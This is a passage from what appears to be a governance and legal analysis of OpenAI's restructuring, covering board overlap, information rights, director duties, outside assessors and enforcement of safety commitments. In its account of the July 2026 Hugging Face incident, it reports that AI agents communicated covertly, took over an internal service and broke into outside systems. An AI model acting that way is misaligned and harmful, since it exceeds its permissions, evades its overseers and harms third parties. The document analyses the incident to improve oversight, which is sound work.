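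Shared directors are also more exposed to investors than parent-only directors, who have no company seat to lose. Not For Private Gain explains that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Those shareholders held 74% of the equity at the restructuring. If votes follow equity, they could have removed three of nine directors in a year by all acting together. Such unity is unlikely, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

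To address these problems, the restructuring agreements provide for annual training on shared directors' duties to each board. Training can help a director notice that a budget question has become a safety question, or that she should not vote, but it cannot make her forget that she approved the launch plan a month earlier. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when dual loyalties have caused a problem, what the directors did about it, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. A lawyer who worked only for the Foundation would probably help more than annual training, because she would be present when the conflict arose.

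### Two reviewers who make the same mistakes

The value of a second review depends on how often the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a company's board and its parent both review every release, and either can stop it. Each misses 20% of unsafe releases. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of unsafe releases get past both (0.2 × 0.2).

Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer makes a mistake, and *r* the correlation between the two reviewers' mistakes. A correlation of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means the two always make them together. The chance that both are wrong is

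*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss an unsafe release if their mistakes are unrelated, and the second adds the effect of the mistakes they share. If *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.8, the chance that both miss it is 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.16, or 16.8%, only slightly below the 20% chance with one reviewer.

Separate reviewers also have a drawback, because each sometimes stops a safe release. Suppose each reviewer stops 10% of safe releases. The chance that at least one of them stops a given safe release is 20% minus the chance that both do. The result is 19% if their mistakes are unrelated and 11.8% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.8.

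| Correlation between mistakes | Unsafe releases both miss | Safe releases at least one halts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 15.4% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

An independent second reviewer catches another 16% of unsafe releases and wrongly halts another 9% of safe ones. If the two reviewers have a correlation of 0.8, these figures fall to 3.2% and 1.8%. In general, a correlation of *r* multiplies both the extra catches and the extra wrongful halts by 1 − *r*.

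The value of a second review therefore depends on the stakes. If 5 of every 100 proposed releases are unsafe, an independent second reviewer prevents 0.8 unsafe releases per hundred and wrongly halts about 8.6 safe ones. The review is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about eleven times the harm of a wrongful halt. That threshold is the same at any correlation below 1. The ratio is surely far higher than eleven for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and a parent should want its reviewers to be as independent as possible in that case. It may be lower for a small change to a chatbot's tone, where a second review would mostly waste time.

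OpenAI could object that parent-only reviewers know less and so make more mistakes, but adding a fairly ignorant outsider can catch as many unsafe releases as adding a knowledgeable insider who thinks like everyone else, provided she doesn't also halt many safe ones. The formula gives a rough check. If the company's board and a well-informed second reviewer each miss 20% of unsafe releases, with a correlation of 0.8, together they miss 16.8%. An independent reviewer could miss 84% and the pair would still miss only 16.8% (0.2 × 0.84). But if the outsider relies on the same managers' summary as the company's board, their mistakes will be correlated even if they have never met, much as they were at AHERF.

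The calculation assumes that both reviewers have the same error rates, that the correlation is the same for both kinds of mistake, and that neither persuades the other. The value of 0.8 is invented, and the correlation between two real boards could be well above or below it. For a shared director who votes twice on the same evidence, it must be close to 1. Holding the SSC's vote before the company's board discusses a launch date would help a little, because the shared members would not yet have committed themselves.

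### What Danish companies show about overlap

Henry Hansmann of Yale and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School studied how foundations govern the companies they own. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, compared 110 Danish companies over roughly five years between 2003 and 2008. A foundation held more than half of the votes in each. They gave each pair of organisations one point for every feature it had from this list:

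- no more than two of the foundation's directors sat on the company's board
- private investors owned some of the company's shares
- some of the company's shares traded on the stock exchange
- the foundation owned more than one company
- the foundation and the company had different addresses
- the foundation's charter gave it a general charitable purpose

The second and third features cannot both be present, so the highest possible score was five. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), an earlier version of the research, called the combined measure "managerial distance". The later version calls it the Foundation Governance Index.

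Each extra point of distance between a company and its foundation was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher. The average return was 5%. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those that shared more.

Returns were highest where some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. On a typical foundation board of six, that meant one person. Companies with no overlap did worse than average, and so did those with more than a quarter. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed without making it dependent, which fits the idea that a few shared directors can supply most of the knowledge. But only 7% of the companies, about eight, had no overlap, so the finding that separation can go too far rests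 on very few cases.

The result for board separation is also weak by itself. Shared directors had at most a marginally significant effect after controls for company size, industry and the other features. The evidence for the combined score was stronger, but the score no longer predicted profits when the analysis was limited to changes within each company, perhaps because few foundations changed their arrangements in those years. Profitable companies might also find it easier to list their shares or pay for outside directors. However, scores from 1998 predicted profits five to ten years later in the 84 companies with enough data, while profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores.

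A finding about chief executives may be more relevant to safety. Each extra point of distance multiplied the odds that a company replaced its chief executive in a given year by about 1.6, and the link seemed stronger when profits were poor. The data did not distinguish dismissals from retirements, but the pattern may mean that distance made appointment power easier to use. OpenAI's Foundation looks weak in that respect.

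Profit is still a poor proxy for safety. The index was meant to capture how strongly a foundation's directors focus on the company's performance, especially its profits. A distant foundation might press the company's managers harder for profit, which could make an AI company less careful. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's Foundation to appoint its own chief executive. Danish companies whose foundations had one were less profitable, but a chief executive who slowed dangerous releases could also reduce profits, so this finding does not settle whether the Foundation would be better off with one.

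Danish savings banks provide less systematic evidence about risk. From 1988, savings associations could become listed banks under foundations, and the law required a majority of each foundation's board to come from the bank's own board. Of the 17 that converted, six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. In 2011 the legislature barred a bank's directors from making up a majority of the foundation's board and barred one person from chairing both. Many banks with ordinary owners failed in the same crisis, so the overlap may have contributed little to the failures. Still, these foundations had a risk to control, and having the bank's own directors as supervisors did not prevent excessive risk-taking.

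### Denmark's recommendation on shared directors

Denmark's Committee on Foundation Governance recommends in *Anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* that most of a foundation's directors should not also sit on the board or in the management of its subsidiaries. It exempts wholly owned holding companies that have no operations of their own. The committee reasons that a foundation needs some distance from the company's board to control the company and its managers.

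The recommendation allows some foundation directors to sit on a subsidiary's board, and the committee accepts that no single model suits every foundation. The recommendation is voluntary, but a foundation that departs from it must explain why and describe what it does instead. If the same rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation, it would have to explain itself, because only two of its directors do not sit on the company's board and it would need six.

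The committee also advises that directors who sit on both boards should not receive bonuses or other incentives from the subsidiary, and that the foundation's directors should not take any of their pay in the subsidiary's shares. These rules would be useful for an AI company that wants to keep some shared directors for their knowledge, because they reduce the directors' personal interest in a launch without taking away their seats. Investments in the company's suppliers would need a separate rule.

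### Novo Nordisk's change of board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Recommendations on Foundation Governance* (2024) counted four of the seven directors elected under the Foundation's articles as independent. Two of the seven sat on the board of Novo Holdings, the company through which the Foundation holds its shares. Only one Foundation director, whom employees had elected, sat on the board of the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that critics nonetheless contrast OpenAI with the Foundation, which they describe as having "a fully independent board".

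The overlap grew in late 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The Foundation wanted to change the company's board faster and more thoroughly than the board did. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates on 14 November, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, became Novo Nordisk's chair as well.

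The Foundation held about three quarters of the votes, so it was certain to win, and its victory shows that appointment power can work on a large listed company. The whole change took a little over three weeks, which is quick for a change of commercial strategy but much too slow to stop a release due on Friday. The dispute was also not about drug safety. Medicines regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk may sell a new drug, so its Foundation does not have to be the last check on a dangerous product.

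The company's senior management changed almost completely around the same time. *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the finance director, Karsten Munk Knudsen, became the eighth member of the executive team to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025. The new board cannot be the reason for all eight, because the previous board had already replaced the chief executive in the summer of 2025.

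The Foundation can still follow the Danish recommendation, because most of its directors are not on the company's board. But a chair sets the agenda, leads the meetings and speaks regularly with the chief executive, so one shared chair can matter more than several ordinary shared directors. If Sørensen's strategy fails, the Foundation's other directors will have to judge their own chair's work. Denmark's rule for savings banks would have forbidden this arrangement. At OpenAI, Taylor also chairs both boards, and only two of the directors who would judge him have no vote on the company's board.

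## What the parent is entitled to know

The OpenAI Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board learn about its models there. The two who sit only on the Foundation's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are the least likely to have helped plan a release before they judge it, so the Foundation's oversight depends heavily on what they have a right to know.

### Four routes to information

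A parent can learn about its company through a director, an observer, its rights as a shareholder, or direct access to the company's staff and products.

A director has the widest legal right to information. Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets her examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to her position, and a company that refuses must prove her purpose is improper. She can also call the head of testing and ask what went wrong. She may not be free to tell the parent what she learns, because directors must keep the company's secrets. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that a shareholder can generally see what its designated representative on the board sees. The same court was stricter in *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024), where an investor had nominated a director but had no power to appoint him.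 OpenAI's shared directors fit *Kalisman* better, since the Foundation alone appoints them and they also sit on its board.

A board observer has only the rights in her contract. Such contracts often let the company ask her to leave while the board talks to its lawyers. If managers withhold a document, she can claim breach of contract, but she has no statute to rely on.

Shareholders can also inspect records under section 220 if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Courts used to order companies to hand over emails when the formal records were sparse. In March 2025 the legislature narrowed the right to a list of mostly formal documents, including the charter, recent financial statements, minutes, and materials the board received in connection with its decisions. A court can add other records only in limited circumstances, for example if the shareholder shows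 a compelling need for them and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. The company has five business days to answer a request before the shareholder can sue.

With direct access, the parent's own people question engineers, read test logs or run tests themselves, as far as a contract allows.

In the earlier example, testers find the chemistry model's flaw on Monday and the release is due on Friday. A director who hears a rumour can demand the test report on Tuesday. An observer will see the report before Thursday's meeting if managers include it in the papers. A shareholder who sends a request on Tuesday may not get an answer until four days after the release. That answer may also leave out the report if it never went to the board. A foundation employee with access to the model might find the flaw herself.

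| Route | Where the right comes from | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Statute | Nearly all records, and in practice the staff | She has to know what to ask about |
| Observer | Contract | Board meetings and papers | She sees what managers send to the board |
| Shareholder | Statute | Mostly formal board records | It is slow |
| Direct access | Contract | Staff, logs and models, as agreed | The parent needs skilled people to use it |

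### What OpenAI promised California

Paragraph 10 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General gives the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Kolter, a strong observer's right. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, and anything else it shares with the board about the safety and security of AI. The paragraph has no exception for legal advice or conflicts of interest. But it covers only the chair. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's observer seat without giving its terms.

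Under paragraph 13, the company must give the Foundation direct access, free of charge, to the staff, research and AI models that the Foundation reasonably requires to support its mission. The two organisations were to set out the details in a Support and Services Agreement, which the company cannot end without the Foundation's written consent. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

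The Foundation seems to have the better argument about this paragraph, because supervising the company must be part of its mission. The company could still argue that the paragraph is about helping the Foundation with its own programmes, since it also covers "operational and programmatic support". The larger problem is that most of the people who would settle a dispute also direct the company that would have to open its files. The Foundation's board could reduce this problem by letting the SSC decide such disputes.

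Paragraph 10 also has a gap, because it entitles Kolter to what the company's board receives, and managers can keep a test result from him without breaking the promise by never sending it to that board. Paragraph 13 could fill the gap, but only if somebody at the Foundation knows enough to ask. Neither paragraph requires managers to tell the SSC when a particular kind of event happens, although the unpublished contract on the SSC's approval right may do so. The memorandum provides for quarterly meetings between California's Attorney General and senior people from the company but sets no schedule for the SSC to meet the company's safety staff.

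A warning can be lost on the way to a board even when nobody hides it. If a researcher's concern has to pass through *n* people, and each passes on a serious concern with probability *q*, it reaches the board with probability *q*ⁿ. With four people who each pass on 80% of serious concerns, only 41% reach the board. Each person may be acting sensibly, because most concerns turn out to be unfounded and a board that hears all of them will stop listening. If researchers could also write directly to the parent's committee, and did so half the time regardless of what happened to the first message, the committee would hear about 70% of serious concerns.

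### How the old board learned of ChatGPT

OpenAI's earlier directors had the strongest of these rights. Yet Helen Toner, one of those directors, says nobody told the nonprofit's board about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, and that the board found out on Twitter. Altman replied that he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events, but he did not address it point by point.

Toner's account can only be about the outside directors, because Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever sat on the board while they ran the company and obviously knew about the launch. So some board members can know about a launch while the directors who are supposed to check them do not.

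The managers may not have thought they were hiding anything. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and developers could already use closely related models. A rule that required notice of every new model might not have covered it, because ChatGPT mainly changed how many people could use the technology and how easily. A parent's right to be notified, like its approval right, should therefore also cover wider access to an existing model.

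The directors' right to inspect records did not help, because a director who has not heard of a launch does not know to ask for the records. Managers must have a duty to inform the parent of such events.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and its longer *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, both published on 26 August 2026.

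| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test and advised that it did not need to stop | On-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut it down | The leaders of the response, who did not see what the message board meant |
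| 6 July | OpenAI reported a software flaw to the service's maker | An outside supplier |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Not public |
| 11–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved and told Hugging Face | OpenAI's investigators and Hugging Face |
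| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | The public |

OpenAI's on-call staff recognised on 27 June that agents were leaving one another messages, but eight days later the people leading the next response did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident, and that it should have responded sooner to some of those signs.

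The leaders of the response had not yet recognised the danger, so the company's board could hardly have heard of it. Kolter could have attended every board meeting in June and read every paper without learning of it, and the company would still have fully kept its promise under paragraph 10.

By 5 July, agents had compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was serious enough to warrant an ordinary report to directors. The company told a software supplier about the flaw the next day. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about the incident, or asked it about resuming the tests on 7 July. The decision to resume seems to fall within the SSC's remit, since the committee oversees safety in "model development" as well as releases.

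The first public sign of the committee's involvement came after the disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI's August summary does not mention the committee. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders do not know whether the committee had a role in the earlier decisions or had heard of the earlier failures.

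If managers told the SSC on 5 July and it accepted the restart, the committee misjudged the information it had, and stronger information rights would not have helped. If they told it nothing until 20 July, the parent could not use its authority over safety during the two weeks when it was most needed.

Direct access might have helped, though hindsight makes this easy to overstate. A Foundation employee who read the company's incident reports could have seen the 27 June alert two weeks before the break-in. She might have agreed with the on-call staff that the test could continue, but she would have had a chance to connect the alert with what another team had seen in May. The company's own staff apparently did not make that connection in time.

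OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run, along with a time limit for pausing after the most severe alerts. Its public description of these changes does not include a point at which staff must tell the SSC.

### The duty to set up a reporting system

In *In re Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court adopted this in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and deliberately ignore the information it provides. A shareholder who sues has to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for years hardly any of these claims got past the first stage.

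*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for a company's most dangerous activity. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Tests in earlier years had repeatedly warned its managers, but the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and did not require managers to pass on such reports. The company replied that it had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It reasoned that these arrangements showed what managers did, but not that the directors themselves had tried to oversee food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

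The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers reported on it when they chose to. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Neither court held a trial on whether the directors were liable, so the two decisions establish what a complaint must allege, but not that these directors acted in bad faith.

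A detailed safety policy is therefore a weak defence if it doesn't get safety information to the board. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how staff should grade a model's dangers, much as Blue Bell's manuals set out how workers should clean machines. A court would also want to know how, and how often, the results reach directors.

Courts apply this duty mainly to breaches of law and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a huge cyberattack, partly because the shareholders could not identify a law the company had broken. Few safety laws used to apply to AI developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, now penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so a board that never hears about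 such failures is more exposed to such a claim than it would have been two years ago.

### Which of the two boards owes it

The operating company's directors clearly owe this duty, because the company trains and tests the models. They owe it to the company itself, even though the company has a parent.

The Foundation's directors probably owe a similar duty. They have duties of care and loyalty to the nonprofit, and its mission and nearly all its wealth depend on this one company. They would struggle to argue that the company's safety was somebody else's concern, especially after setting up a committee to oversee it. But courts have developed the *Caremark* duty mostly in cases about businesses, and they usually treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate. It is therefore less certain how much a nonprofit parent's board must find out for itself.

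OpenAI's structure creates a difficulty because its safety committee, the SSC, belongs to the parent, while the company's board has the clearer legal duty. Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from their own committees, the company's staff, or experts selected with reasonable care by or on behalf of the company. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, which chose its members. A court might still accept the company's reliance on it, but the directors would be safer if they also received and discussed safety reports themselves.

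The company's directors might assume that the SSC is overseeing safety, while the SSC waits for papers that come through the company's board. Such a gap apparently went unnoticed for years at the Redlands surgery centre. At OpenAI, the nine shared directors reduce this risk because they know what both boards have been told. The simplest remedy would be a written rule requiring managers to report serious incidents to the company's board and the SSC on the same day.

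Anthropic has less of this problem because its safety and risk committee is part of the company's own board. Its trustees depend on reports from the company, but nobody could reasonably think the trustees had taken over the directors' duty.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that a company's officers also have a duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. An OpenAI executive who deliberately hid a sign like the one in late May could breach that duty. But these reports go to the chief executive or the company's board, so the duty does not by itself ensure that the Foundation is told.

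### Who would read it

A right to documents is of little use if nobody has time to read them. The SSC's five members all have other work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the announced hires work on grants and general operations.

At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He testified that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The campaign considers this a worrying sign of how OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation. A supervisor does not need to duplicate the research it supervises, just as a bank regulator does not need to make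 loans. But a bank regulator does employ examiners, and Taylor's description of the nonprofit leaves little room for staff in a similar role.

The SSC needs staff to help with the reading. If the company's monitoring systems produce 200 alerts a week that deserve a second look, and each takes 15 minutes, the reviews add up to 50 hours. That is 10 hours a week for each member of the SSC, on top of reading test results and attending meetings. Two full-time employees could comfortably review the alerts and bring the committee the three or four that seemed most serious.

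The Foundation could borrow these people from the company, because paragraph 13 covers the company's employees. Borrowed staff would know the systems well and could start quickly. But they would still depend on the company for pay and promotion, which is awkward for someone whose job is to find what its managers missed. The Foundation could easily afford a small staff of its own.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish what money, people and access to technology the SSC receives, with figures outsiders can compare from year to year. It has also asked how the company told the committee about this summer's incidents. Both requests seem reasonable, and neither would require OpenAI to publish anything about its models.

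### Three researchers write to the committee

Staff often know about a problem long before a board does, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023, when much of their case against Altman came from executives. In October 2026, the week after OpenAI dismissed them, three safety researchers wrote to the SSC and two other bodies at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the way the company handled the dismissals has made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

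All three had done work related to what the SSC oversees. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had worked on the incident and on an effort by several companies to keep models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

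In the letter, the researchers deny leaking information to the technology news site The Information for an article about models that are harder to monitor. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed, and say the rules for the investigation were still being written while it was under way. Wang says she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, had asked for the access to be removed, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. This is the researchers' version. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people over confidential information, and the letter alone is not enough to establish whether OpenAI had them.

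Korbak and colleagues describe close contact with outside experts, and freedom to disagree inside the company, as safety mechanisms in themselves. If they are right that staff no longer know which conversations could cost them their jobs, fewer warnings will reach the parent, whatever commitments the memorandum contains. That could happen even if every dismissal was justified, because the remaining employees have to guess what they are allowed to say. The researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever side is right about what happened.

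SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Under paragraph 10, a safety report that reaches the company's board should also reach Kolter. But with quarterly sharing, a report from late May could lawfully have reached the directors after the break-in at Hugging Face was over. The SSC could ask for its own copy of every such report on the day it arrives.

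### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators now offer the SSC another source of information. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to examine how well OpenAI aligns and monitors its models, including models that only its staff use.

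The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see selected evaluations and a handful of models, at least one of them internal. It can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI also approves the individual assessors. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a record of which requests OpenAI refused.

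Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

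These limits matter because the warning signs before the summer's Hugging Face break-in were scattered among teams. An assessor who could read the teams' messages or talk freely to the on-call staff would have had a better chance of putting those signs together than one who reviews a selected set of tests.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. He quotes some of the more generous terms, such as METR's freedom to set its own priorities within its study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and which looks to him more like a contractor.

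The assessors keep control of their conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence they publish. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The model that did most to cause the Hugging Face incident was internal-only, so the public could not expect to read Transluce's results on a model like it.

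Transluce will give the SSC the complete findings without redactions, which is an important improvement on paragraph 10. The findings go to the parent's committee without passing through the company's board, so managers cannot filter them, although managers have already influenced what the assessors could examine.

The committee also helps settle disputes. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the SSC and, if that is not enough, take its concerns directly to the committee. Transluce does not describe the committee's answer as binding, and the agreement lets OpenAI decide on extra access. The committee's opinion may still carry some weight, because managers who refuse an assessor a document know that the SSC can delay their next release until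 it has seen enough.

It is harder to predict how the SSC would use a right of final decision if it had one. Three of its five members are also directors of the company, and a dispute over a redaction might require the committee to weigh the company's commercial secrets against the public's interest in a finding. The mission-only clause may not help, because some people may not see a redaction that protects intellectual property as a safety matter. The committee could reasonably leave these disputes to Kolter and Christiano.

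The SSC needs its own staff as well as the assessors. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months, and both assessors are studying questions they agreed on with OpenAI in advance. Someone at the Foundation has to read the reports, notice what they leave out, and check in the spring whether the company has fixed the problems the assessors found.

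## Who can enforce a safety commitment

If outside assessors find in the spring that OpenAI has not fixed a problem, someone still has to make the company fix it. Whether anyone can depends largely on the kind of document that contains OpenAI's promise.

### One promise in five forms

Suppose an AI company promises that outside experts will test every new model before release. If the promise is only a policy on its website, managers can quickly rewrite it, and nobody can sue just because the company broke it. The promise is much firmer in a contract with the parent foundation, but the two parties can agree to cancel it, and usually nobody else can enforce it. The company could also put the promise in its charter or in an agreement with a regulator, or a legislature could make it law.

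| Form | OpenAI's example | Who can change it | Who can sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework | The company | Nobody directly, though a regulator can sue over misleading claims about it | Nothing on the policy alone |
| Contract | The Safety and Security Committee's (SSC's) approval right | The Foundation and the company together | Either of them | Performance or damages |
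| Charter provision | Mission-only clause | The company's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's consent for some changes | Stockholders, usually on the company's behalf | Compliance, or reversal of a decision |
| Agreement with a regulator | California memorandum | Both parties, in writing | The Attorney General or the Foundation | Compliance |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | The legislature | The Attorney General | Civil penalties |

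A company can turn a nonbinding promise into a binding one. In a May 2025 letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business, but OpenAI was still free to reverse that commitment. Since October 2025, the memorandum has made the same promise binding for as long as the Foundation holds its special shares.

The *OpenAI Charter* is harder to classify. Despite its name, it is a statement of principles, not the company's corporate charter (its certificate of incorporation). It includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The restructuring agreements require the company to publish the document and describe it as the principles the company will use. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise would have to be in the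 certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it is not there. An attorney general could object if OpenAI took the document down, but would have a harder time making the company keep its promise to stop competing.

### The mission-only clause

Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law sets no rule for how much weight to give each. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve.

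OpenAI's mission-only clause replaces this balance on safety and security issues. Paragraph 8 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General says the company's charter requires directors to consider "only the Mission" on those issues, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI still describes its company in general terms as one that must consider the broader interests of all stakeholders, which is accurate for decisions about prices or offices but not for decisions about whether a model is safe.

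Suppose the six-week repair to the chemistry model in the earlier example would cost $300 million in sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that sum against a small chance that someone makes a banned poison, and a court would be unlikely to second-guess them. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the $300 million as a loss to stockholders.

Directors might still count the $300 million as a cost to the mission. A director could sincerely believe that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to make AGI benefit humanity, and that it needs money to do so. The clause does not clearly rule out this reasoning, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove that the director was really thinking about the share price. If directors delay a product, the clause probably protects them against stockholders who say they wasted money. It is probably less useful against directors who release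 a product too soon.

A stockholder could also challenge the shield by arguing that a charter cannot remove the duty in section 365, under which a PBC's directors "shall" balance the three interests. Paragraph 8 relies on section 141(a), which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. No Delaware court seems to have decided whether that power extends to the balancing duty. The clause will probably survive, because Delaware judges usually enforce clear charter terms and OpenAI's investors had notice of this one.

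### Who may sue a public benefit corporation

The people whom a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot sue it for neglecting them. Under Delaware law, directors do not owe them a duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for breaking into its computers, as any victim could, but not for failing to balance Hugging Face's interests against those of stockholders.

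Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Not For Private Gain reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. At that valuation, 2% is worth about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could realistically bring a case.

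Section 367 covers only the balancing duty. A stockholder who accused the directors of breaking the mission-only clause could argue that the threshold does not apply, because the clause forbids balancing. OpenAI would probably reply that the clause only modifies the same duty. A plaintiff who won that argument would still normally be suing on the company's behalf, and so would first have to ask the board to bring the case or show that most of its members could not judge the request fairly. Investors who bought shares to make money also have little reason to sue over a model that was released too early.

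The Foundation has the best reason to sue and easily enough shares. It could enforce the charter as a stockholder, or the SSC's approval right as a party to the contract. But the Foundation's board would have to decide to sue the company's directors, and most of its members are among those directors. A lawsuit could also lower the value of the Foundation's stake, and Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement points out that the Foundation's warrant for more shares rewards it for favouring speed.

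A parent also has good reasons to be slow to sue its subsidiary. It can replace a director or refuse consent to a release in less time than a lawsuit takes, and a foundation that often sued its own company would have chosen its directors badly. But the threat of a lawsuit is useful only if someone without a conflict of interest can carry it out. If the Foundation let Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano decide matters on which the two organisations' interests diverge, it could also authorise them to hire lawyers and sue.

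### What the attorneys general can do

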